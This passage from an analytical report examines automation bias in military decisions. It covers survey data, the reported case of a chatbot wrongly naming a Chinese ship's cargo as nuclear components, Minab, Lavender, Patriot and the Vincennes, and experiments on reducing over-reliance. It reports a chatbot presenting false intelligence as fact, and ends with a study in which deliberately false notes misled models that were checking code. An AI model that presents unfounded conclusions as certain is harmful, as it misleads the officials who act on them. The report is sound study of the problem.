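Trust was about 0.65 for features that made no difference, such as whether the technology worked on the ground or in space. On the original scale, that is about 3.6 out of 5, or mild trust. Lushenko has described the officers' attitudes in two quite different ways, both compatible with that average. *Trust but verify* (2024), apparently about the same survey, says that they question the merits of working with AI, while a later policy brief says that soldiers generally trust it.

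The officers were rating a battlefield technology, though Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions. An officer could trust a sensor that is right 95 per cent of the time and still doubt a program's prediction about whether a rival will surrender. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and invites researchers who disagree to repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war, which would be worth doing.

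Lushenko also concludes that the results contradict the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. Ratings can't settle that question, because reported trust poorly predicted how much a robot influenced the cadets' moral choices. The officers' preference for shared control could even increase over-reliance if everyone else becomes less vigilant because a colleague is supposed to be checking.

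### From an analyst's query to a briefing line

Most leaders will see a model's advice only after several other people have rewritten it. In a hypothetical case, an analyst asks a model about a neighbouring country's army, and the answer passes through two offices before it reaches a minister.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Model's answer | Fuel convoys near the border fit preparations for an attack, but they also fit the annual exercise. Three of the four reports may come from the same source. |
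| Analyst's report | Fuel convoys near the border are consistent with preparations for an attack, although an exercise is possible. |
| Department's summary | Fuel convoys suggest preparations for an attack. |
| Minister's briefing | The neighbour is preparing to attack. |

Nobody in this chain lied, but each writer had less space than the last and cut what seemed least important. They dropped the doubt about the sources first, then the exercise, and none of them mentioned the model. If each of the three writers keeps a given caveat 70 per cent of the time, it reaches the minister 34 per cent of the time (0.7³).

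Reports written entirely by people lose caveats in the same way. But if the minister telephones to ask how sure the analyst is, an analyst who read the four reports can explain the doubts about them, while one who read only the model's answer may have nothing to add to it. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which relays CNN's report of a chatbot's false guess about a Chinese cargo ship, suggests that an error that begins with one analyst's query can spread far beyond that analyst.

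Whether a briefing mentions the model can affect how cautiously a leader reads it. The experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiments could be more cautious about AI's analysis because the researchers told them it came from AI. A minister whose briefing says only that "the neighbour is preparing to attack" has no reason to apply the same caution. However, mentioning the model could also lead a minister to dismiss a sound warning.

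Without the label, one opinion can also look like two. Suppose the minister thinks an attack and an exercise are equally likely, and then two agencies warn of an attack. If each warning is four times as likely before an attack as before an exercise, two independent warnings raise the odds of an attack to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If both agencies copied the same answer from the same model, the second warning adds no evidence, and the odds should be 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

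Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, worry that the US president could receive conflicting AI recommendations in a nuclear crisis, because the country's 18 intelligence organisations often cooperate badly and each may use its own AI systems. The president could instead receive a single compromise that hides the conflict. Conflicting recommendations are probably safer, because the president can at least see that the question is open.

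No one knows how often caveats and labels disappear. The experiments on experts and officers showed them the information about AI directly, so those studies did not test what happens to a recommendation on its way up to a decision-maker.

### Should AI inform a decision to go to war?

Erskine and Miller expect AI to play a growing part in states' decisions to start a war or intervene in one, which scholars call the "resort to force", although they accept that this is still speculation. They point out that international talks on military AI have mostly dealt with weapons and targeting, which matter once a war has begun.

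Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of any decision to use them. But a president who approved a model's recommendation without understanding it would not break that agreement.

One objection to using AI for these decisions is that people lose skills they don't practise. Other objections concern moral judgment. In Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy briefs for the Australian government, Neil Renic argues that the speed and false confidence of these systems dull people's sense of how tragic violence is, and so make unwise wars more likely. Erskine adds that leaders may come to feel that the machine shares their responsibility. A confident prediction can also make a war seem justified when the case for it is doubtful.

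The argument that relying on models erodes skill is plausible, but it probably applies more to advisers than to leaders, because few presidents have had much practice at deciding to start a war. An analyst might spend ten years correcting a model's assessments and then head an agency without having learned to write one from scratch. That loss would take years to appear, and a workshop or survey would not detect it.

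Supporters reply that leaders' unaided judgment is often poor. In a crisis, leaders may be exhausted, frightened and surrounded by people who agree with them. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, in another of the briefs, suggest that AI could help leaders see that a rival may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused it. They illustrate this with thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that alarmed some Soviet officials. NATO's commanders might have learned from a model how the exercise looked from Moscow.

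It might not have, though, because a model that explains Able Archer well today has learned from histories written afterwards. In a new crisis, it would have to work from whatever was known at the time. Sarah Logan notes in her brief on intelligence analysis that language models learn mostly from online text, much of it in English, which is a poor guide to the private fears of a government that works in another language. Wheeler and Holmes themselves warn that relying too heavily on AI could damage diplomacy, because trust between rivals often grows out of meeting in person.

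Critics and supporters disagree partly because critics tend to compare AI with a wise leader who has time to think, while supporters compare it with a tired one who does not. Both kinds of leader exist, and sometimes the same person is both at different times.

A model's effect on a decision also depends on what the leader asks. Chivvis and Kavanagh say an AI assistant could correct groupthink if officials used it to attack their preferred plan or look for alternatives they had missed. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle showed that a model will not necessarily do this unprompted. A cabinet that asks a model to improve a flawed plan may therefore get a more polished plan with the same flaw.

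### Leaders who consult chatbots

Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used AI tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) reports that his example questions included "should we think the complete opposite?", which is the right kind of question to ask.

The remark caused an outcry, and his spokesperson said that Kristersson did not give the chatbots sensitive information (UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, citing the Guardian). Withholding it protects secrets, but a second opinion on a foreign policy question is less useful if the model lacks the confidential facts that make the question difficult. Kristersson was also speaking about his work in general and did not describe a decision that a chatbot had changed.

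The best-known military case is even less clear. Major General William Taylor, then acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told DefenseScoop in October 2025 that "Chat and I are really close lately". Militarnyi's *Some U.S. Military Personnel, Including Generals, Begin Using Generative Chatbots for Decision-Making*, drawing on Business Insider, said he used the technology to analyse how he makes military and personal decisions. The Blaze wrote that he used it to make decisions affecting his troops, and later published a reply from his headquarters.

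Those two descriptions differ greatly, because a general who asks a chatbot where to send a brigade is taking advice, whereas asking it to look for patterns in past decisions is more like keeping a diary. None of these accounts identifies an order that Taylor gave because of a chatbot.

The evidence on diplomats is even thinner. Most of their known uses of language models do not involve advice on a decision. The Carnegie workshop covered diplomacy but did not test any diplomats' decisions, and the George Mason game had one player in the role of deputy secretary of state. Neither shows what an ambassador would do if a model advised rejecting the best available offer.

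Senior officials will talk to researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 111 practitioners, including former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. But the survey asked for their opinions of AI, while an experiment would have to give them AI advice and observe what they did.

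## What do known incidents show about reliance on machines?

In spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo and an analyst had not caught the mistake. This is the clearest reported case of an official relying on a language model's wrong answer in a military operation. The evidence is better for some older incidents, because official investigators questioned the crews and examined recorded data, but those incidents did not involve language models.

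Four questions help separate automation bias from other failures: what the machine's output was, who could have checked it, whether they did, and how good the evidence is.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. The fullest summary of their account is Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), which gives this sequence:

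1. During the war with Iran, US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, obtained intelligence about the manifest (cargo list) of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess it.
3. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
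4. The analyst used AI a second time to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated across the military.
5. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
6. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that a chatbot had helped to produce it and had got the cargo wrong, and they called off the operation.

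The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The account depends entirely on anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the key passage from CNN, in which four sources describe the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said aircraft were in the air. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so nobody has officially confirmed or denied the story.

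Other outlets changed some details when they retold it.

| | CNN's account | A different version |
|---|---|---|
| Who misidentified the cargo? | The chatbot | An analyst, according to the summary above the article in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) |
| Who discovered that AI had helped to write the report? | Officials who examined it before the operation | A Special Operations Command analyst, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* |
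| Where did the analyst work? | Special Operations Command | Its Pacific branch, according to Raw Story |

The second difference matters most because it changes who caught the error. In CNN's text, an analyst put together a report that passed the error on, and officials further along the chain caught it when they "dug deeper" into the report. The Jerusalem Post seems to have misread this as the analyst making the discovery. The third difference may not be a contradiction, because the Pacific command is part of Special Operations Command.

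### Who relied on the chatbot?

The analyst made a commission error by passing on a false answer. Automation bias is the most likely explanation, since the analyst had asked about a specific set of intelligence and could presumably have checked the chatbot's conclusion against it. But CNN's sources did not explain why the analyst missed the mistake. The analyst may have been short of time, or unable to open some of the secret material the chatbot used.

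The commanders made a different mistake. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the standard format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product. If the commanders did not know a chatbot had produced the finding, they were trusting a colleague and an established reporting system rather than a machine.

People did stop the operation, so the case also provides some support for human review. None of the published accounts explains why the officials took a closer look. If the military always re-examines the intelligence before a boarding, a normal safeguard worked, although very late. But the case is weaker evidence for human review if the operation was stopped only because one officer happened to have doubts.

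Menon, in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, notes that CNN did not identify the AI system and could not establish what the cargo was or whether it posed a threat. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. A former senior official told CNN that this distinction means little, because the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". Without knowing the model, outsiders cannot test whether it often makes this kind of mistake.

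Not knowing what the cargo was also makes it hard to judge how large the chatbot's error was. One source called the report "entirely false", but mistaking industrial pumps for centrifuge parts would have been more understandable than inventing the parts. The same source said the report "almost started a war". That was a judgment about what might have followed, and a boarding could also have ended in a diplomatic protest.

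Intelligence agencies have made a similar mistake without a chatbot. In 1993, the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The dispute lasted for weeks, until inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. A language model may speed up the process, since one analyst can use it to turn raw material into a finished report without a second person having to read the sources. CNN's sources did not say how long the 2026 report took to produce, so this is a guess.

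### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile struck a girls' primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The Associated Press article *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. Many people have linked the strike to AI because American forces were using Maven, but nobody has published evidence that Maven, or the language model inside it, proposed the school as a target.

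The best-supported explanation is that the military used old data. According to Military Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school.

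These two explanations are compatible, but they point to different failures. If no current record mentioned the school, the people who maintained the data had failed to keep it up to date. If somebody had written a note about the school, the military had the right information but failed to get it to the people who approved the strike. An officer could have missed the note while reading the file, or it could have been in a separate system that the officer never opened.

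Others suspect that AI sped up targeting so much that people could not review targets properly. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of coordinates in the first 24 hours and enabled American forces to hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. Careful review could still have been possible at that rate, about one target every 86 seconds, because many people can work at once. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, which a team with 21 people on duty around the clock could complete in a day. Staff could also have reviewed many of the targets before the war began.

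Speed might still have contributed if there were too few qualified reviewers. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a dying career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. Software can increase the number of targets much faster than an army can train people to check them. Even so, Shanahan said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

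The kind of check matters as well as its length. An officer who spent an hour comparing the coordinates with the same outdated database would have found a match, while one who spent two minutes looking at a recent satellite image might have seen a playground.

| Possible explanation | Public evidence | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The data were out of date | CNN's sources on the preliminary findings | The date when somebody last updated the entry for the site |
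| Staff missed a note | The Decoder's account | Where the note was and who opened it |
| The pace left too little time for review | The number of targets on the first day | The time that staff spent on each target |
| Officers trusted Maven's output too much | None published | Whether Maven proposed the school and what the officers saw |

The official findings could answer these questions, but the Pentagon has been slow to publish them. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the results were still unpublished in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress called for the findings to be released that month.

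The most recent account of the investigation is PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from 19 September. PressTV attributes that phrase to the inquiry and reports that officials involved in the inquiry said the military knew within hours that it was responsible. PressTV is Iranian state media and has an interest in finding the US at fault, although its account fits the earlier reports. Calling the failures "preventable" means that somebody could have caught them, but it doesn't show whether the people who missed them were relying on AI.

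For now, Minab is better evidence of a failure to verify intelligence than of automation bias. That would change if the investigation found that officers had skipped a check because Maven produced the coordinates.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

Lavender is an Israeli system that used machine learning, but not a language model, to rate how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant. Most of what the public knows about its use comes from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

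They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then allowed officers to use the lists without examining the underlying intelligence each time. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and that he added nothing as a human except a "stamp of approval".

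The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition of a target and the army's own rules.

Both sides could be partly right, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. A rule requiring an independent examination does not guarantee that the examination takes longer than 20 seconds. But six officers' accounts cannot show how every unit worked throughout the war, and the military has not published records of review times that would settle the question.

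If the officers are right, the review could have caught very few mistakes. Checking that a target is male catches a woman whom the system marked by mistake, but not a male police officer, aid worker or relative who had borrowed a militant's phone. A 10 per cent error rate would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly. In the checking rule, *d* was close to zero for most errors, and *L* was a human life and often the lives of the target's family.

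The number of targets did not require such short reviews. At 20 seconds each, one officer working eight hours a day could review all 37,000 names in 26 days. Thirty officers could spend ten minutes on each name and finish in the same time. Ten minutes might still have been too short, but it would have given an officer time to look at the intelligence.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The officers knew about the estimated error rate and said their superiors had accepted it, so the main problem was policy. An officer who had learned to distrust the machine would still have had the same instructions and the same queue.

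But attitudes to the machine seem to have mattered too. One officer told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness "made it easier". His greater trust in the machine may be reasonable, since grief can distort judgment. But his comment about coldness suggests that the machine reduced his sense of responsibility, an effect that laboratory studies have struggled to isolate.

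### The Patriot losses of 2003

Official inquiries examined two friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq in which American Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen. Patriot's software classifies objects by how they fly and by other signals, and the system can fire automatically or wait for a crew member's approval.

On 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew's equipment sent an electronic request for identification and received no reply. The crew fired because they believed they were under attack.

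The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several reasons why they accepted the wrong classification:

- The crew had about one minute to decide.
- The software used broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, instead of narrower ones that suited the threat from Iraq.
- Their training had concentrated on recognising general threats, not on spotting false alarms.
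- Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the full picture of the airspace.
- The Tornado's own identification system had probably failed.

The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore have been a kind of check, but would have seemed very dangerous to a crew who believed a missile was coming towards them.

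The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both losses in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation could kill the crew and the people they were protecting. But in the main phase of the war, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

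Given those numbers, even a low false alarm rate matters. If the software detected all nine real missiles but misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of all its alarms would be false. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every alarm for that type was false, however rarely the software raised one.

The Tornado case is good evidence of automation bias, because the Army had taught its crews to trust the software more than was justified in those conditions. But even a perfectly sceptical crew would have had only one minute to decide, with incomplete information and no reply from the aircraft.

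The second loss, on 2 April, shows a different problem. Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had displayed a false ballistic missile track. A commander ordered the launchers into the "ready" state in case they were needed. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

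The commander had accepted a false track but had not decided to shoot at it. Misunderstanding what a machine will do by itself is a different failure from trusting its advice too much, and a warning about false tracks might not have prevented it. Officials using language models that can act as well as advise could make the same mistake, for instance by approving a draft without realising that the software will also send it.

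In a similar loss in December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though this time the crew survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people aboard the cruiser mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile, and that the Navy's investigation traced the mistake to a series of problems. The ship was defending against real missiles and drones at the time, so attributing the mistake to trust in a machine would require evidence of what the ship's displays showed.

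### The airliner shot down by the USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them to attack, although their Aegis combat system had correctly tracked it as climbing.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's recollections with the data Aegis had recorded. The tapes showed the airliner at about 12,000 feet and still climbing when the captain fired, but several crew members had reported or remembered a descent. Fogarty attributed much of the discrepancy to stress and to an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack the crew expected. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner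 had taken off only about seven minutes before the captain fired.

Aegis had the correct altitude, but the large screens in the control room did not show it. Operators had to find it on a small readout and compare successive numbers to see whether the aircraft was climbing, which was hard to do under pressure. There is no evidence that anyone read the correct altitude, understood that the aircraft was climbing and decided that Aegis was wrong, so the common description of a crew rejecting a correct machine makes the incident sound more deliberate than it was.

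The crew also gave too much weight to another electronic signal. An operator's equipment picked up an identification code associated with Iranian military aircraft. Fogarty concluded that it probably came from a military plane at Bandar Abbas, the airport Flight 655 had just left. The operator had left the equipment pointed at that area and wrongly connected the code with the airliner. This mistake and the crew's failure to notice a correct signal both supported the idea that an F-14 was attacking.

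*Sea of Lies*, a 1992 Newsweek investigation by John Barry and Roger Charles, reports that a sailor looked for the aircraft in a timetable of commercial flights but missed the listing because the room was dark and the time zones were confusing. Flight 655 had also left 27 minutes late. An officer warned the captain that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody confirmed this before the captain fired.

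The *Vincennes* crew in effect relied too little on automation, because the altitude data that Aegis had recorded were more accurate than what the crew believed. A rule that crews should distrust automation would therefore have been dangerous here. However, the incident is weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

### Which cases show automation bias?

The cases fall into different categories, and the Patriot losses need separate rows because the crew chose to fire in only one of them.

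| Case | Most likely failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, the analyst | Automation bias, though a deadline or lack of access is possible | Anonymous sources in one CNN investigation |
| Chinese ship, the commanders | Trust in an unlabelled report from a colleague | The same sources |
| Minab school | Outdated data and poor verification, with AI's role unknown | Leaks about an unpublished investigation |
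| Lavender | Over-reliance that superiors permitted, if the officers are right | Six anonymous officers, disputed by the military |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Automation bias, made worse by time pressure and poor information | British and American official inquiries |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | A false track and confusion about when the system would fire | An official review and later accounts |
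| USS *Vincennes* | Misread and overlooked data under stress | An official investigation with recorded data |

The Tornado incident is the strongest example of automation bias, and the Chinese ship incident is the strongest one involving a language model. The Patriot crew had a minute to act, while the people who received the report about the ship had time to launch aircraft and assemble a boarding party. The failure to check the ship's cargo earlier is therefore harder to excuse, even though the outcome was much better.

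Responsibility also extended beyond the "human in the loop". In every case, someone else had shaped what the person who acted saw, whether by setting a missile classifier's criteria, leaving a database out of date or formatting a chatbot's guess as a standard report. Blaming the person who acted for trusting the machine can leave those earlier problems uncorrected.

### Why incidents cannot give a rate

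Public incidents cannot show how often people over-rely on machines. They include only a small, unrepresentative share of the wrong recommendations that people followed, and they do not show how many wrong recommendations people received. In an invented example of how misleading incidents could be, two commands use machines that are wrong 1 per cent of the time.

| | Command A | Command B |
|---|---|---|
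| Recommendations | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 50 | 100 |
| Share of those that become public | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected number of public incidents | 1 | 1 |
| Over-reliance rate | 50% | 1% |

Command A's staff catch half of the machine's wrong recommendations, and Command B's catch 99 per cent. Command B still acts on twice as many wrong recommendations because it uses the machine much more. A newspaper reader would see one incident at each command and might wrongly conclude that the two staffs were equally careless.

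Public cases can make over-reliance look more or less common than it is. Journalists have little reason to report that an analyst caught and deleted a chatbot's mistake, so public cases overrepresent failures. But a false report that only sends a patrol to an empty field may also never become public, and investigators may not discover that AI wrote it. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but did not say how many there were or what resulted.

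Cases in which officials reject good advice are even harder to detect. If an officer dismisses a correct warning and nothing happens, the warning looks like a false alarm. The *Vincennes* case is an exception because the disaster led to an investigation and Aegis had kept a recording. If a staff rejects a language model's sound recommendation, there may be no comparable evidence, especially if nobody saves the conversation.

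To estimate both rates, an intelligence agency would have to randomly sample its AI-assisted reports, including those that caused no trouble, and have independent analysts check them against the original sources. It would also need records of the advice that staff rejected. The agency could then compare the Chinese ship case with hundreds of others to find out whether that analyst's mistake was unusual.

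## What reduces over-reliance, and have militaries adopted it?

In experiments, people follow a machine's wrong advice less often if they commit to their own answer first, if the advice includes a plain statement of uncertainty, or if they can open the source behind a claim. Most of these measures take time, and some also lead people to reject good advice. Militaries have promised training against automation bias, and the Pentagon changed Maven after the strike on the school in Minab. There is little public evidence that either step has helped officers catch a machine's mistakes.

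### Deciding first

The best-known experiment is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the AI's advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to give their own answer first, ask for the advice or wait for it. These hurdles, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so staff may switch the safeguard off if an army lets them choose their own software settings.

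Recording an answer before seeing the AI's takes time. An analyst who spends five minutes doing this for each of 20 reports a day loses 100 minutes. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found another drawback among 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. People who have written down an answer may defend it against both good and bad advice.

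### Admitting doubt

A model's answers can also express uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the answers less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

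A model's warnings are useful only if they appear on the claims most likely to be wrong. Suppose a briefing contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and an analyst has time to check 20. If the model marks 20 claims as doubtful and 8 of those are false, the analyst can find 8 errors by checking them. If the model marks 20 claims at random, the analyst will find about 2. If it marks all 100, the warnings don't help the analyst choose which claims to check.

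Most people cannot tell how confident a model is from its ordinary prose. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that users overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made users more confident, even though the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, users were better at judging which answers to believe.

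### Why explanations can make things worse

An explanation gives people a reason to believe an AI's answer, even when the answer is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge reviews and solve law-school logic questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found the same effect for a language model in an experiment with 308 people.

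Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The AI named an exit, and some participants also saw its proposed route. Seeing the route reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where checking whether a marked path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. It made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve without much effort.

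The checking rule predicts both results. An explanation that only sounds good raises the reader's estimate of *r*, the model's reliability, which makes a check seem less worthwhile. An explanation that points to something the reader can test lowers *c*, the time a check takes. In the earlier example, where the model was right 99.5 per cent of the time, a check prevented an average of 3 minutes of loss but took 10 minutes, so it was not worth making. If the model pointed to the exact sentence it had relied on and the check took only 2 minutes, the check would be worth making.

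A reader can check a proposed path through a maze by looking for walls that block it, but few strategic questions allow such a simple check. An explanation of why a rival will back down doesn't, so it is more likely to persuade readers than to help them find a mistake.

### Links to sources

In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on the model's wrong answers when it provided sources, and also when its explanation contradicted itself. The second result suggests that some readers use explanations to look for mistakes. Readers would lose that clue if a model's explanations were always consistent.

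A link can also reassure people who never open it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu et al., 2023) audited four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences the engines wrote. About a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. Current systems are probably better, but an official still needs to know whether anyone has read the source.

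*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of checking factual claims in a study of 80 people. Those who read a language model's explanation took about a minute per claim, while those who read retrieved passages took about two and a half minutes. The groups were about equally accurate overall, but when the model's explanation was wrong, its readers did much worse than those who had read the passages.

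At those speeds, checking a 40-claim briefing against passages would take an hour longer than checking it against explanations. An intelligence agency could reasonably reserve the slower check for the two or three claims on which a decision depends.

### Asking for the other side

Si and colleagues also had the model argue both for and against each claim. Seeing both sides raised people's accuracy from about a third to just over half on claims where the model's one-sided explanation had been wrong, but lowered it from nearly nine in ten to under three in four where that explanation had been right.

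The fall matters because a competent model is right far more often than it is wrong. But the measure suits decisions where a mistake would be disastrous, and a model can write the opposing case in seconds and an official can read it in a few minutes. The opposing case can also introduce an option missing from the list, which a warning about uncertainty cannot do.

### Training on known errors

Letting people experience a machine's failures seems to reduce over-reliance more than describing those failures does. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some of the aid's rare failures in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, although many still checked too little.

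Teaching people about automation bias has had partial success. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that such training reduced commission errors (such as acting on a false alarm) in a flight simulation, but not omission errors (such as missing a problem that set off no alarm). Two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, which suggests that a second officer is not a safeguard in itself.

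Newer evidence is less encouraging. A course on AI did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from over-reliance, and nobody has shown that education explains the West Point cadets' lower error rate.

Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, mainly argues that the Army cannot assume civilian findings will hold in combat and must produce its own evidence. He wants soldiers to practise with faulty AI at combat training centres, where researchers could also deprive units of sleep and measure how their errors change. He proposes testing whether soldiers respond differently to confidence scores, ranked lists and coloured symbols. He also describes NASA experiments in which an electronic checklist gave flight crews wrong cues. Those crews followed the wrong cues more often than crews with paper checklists, and talked to each other less before deciding.

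### Holding people responsible

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. So it matters what a commander asks officers to account for. A targeting cell that has to explain why it processed so few targets is under pressure to check less.

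Professionals may respond differently to being held accountable. An earlier experiment with 25 airline pilots, *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), found that telling pilots they were accountable made no difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Requiring officers to sign a form might therefore add little for those who already feel responsible, and might not make the others feel responsible.

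Accountability can also lead officers to follow the AI because, as Hay points out, a mistake is easier to defend if the AI recommended it. An army could reduce that imbalance by reviewing a sample of decisions that followed the AI and decisions that overrode it, including those that turned out well. These reviews would also provide the kind of feedback that, together with rewards, helped people rely on AI more appropriately in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

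### Having software check the software

A second model could do some of the checking, if it is not just as likely to accept false information. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool*, using a task with known answers. In 16,572 examinations across 11 model configurations, language models checked pieces of computer code for security flaws with the help of notes from another program, some of which were deliberately false.

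False notes that the code contained a safety check did the most harm, reducing the share of real flaws that some models found by up to 19 percentage points. Accuracy never fell significantly after false notes that a check was missing, because the models looked for the check and found it.

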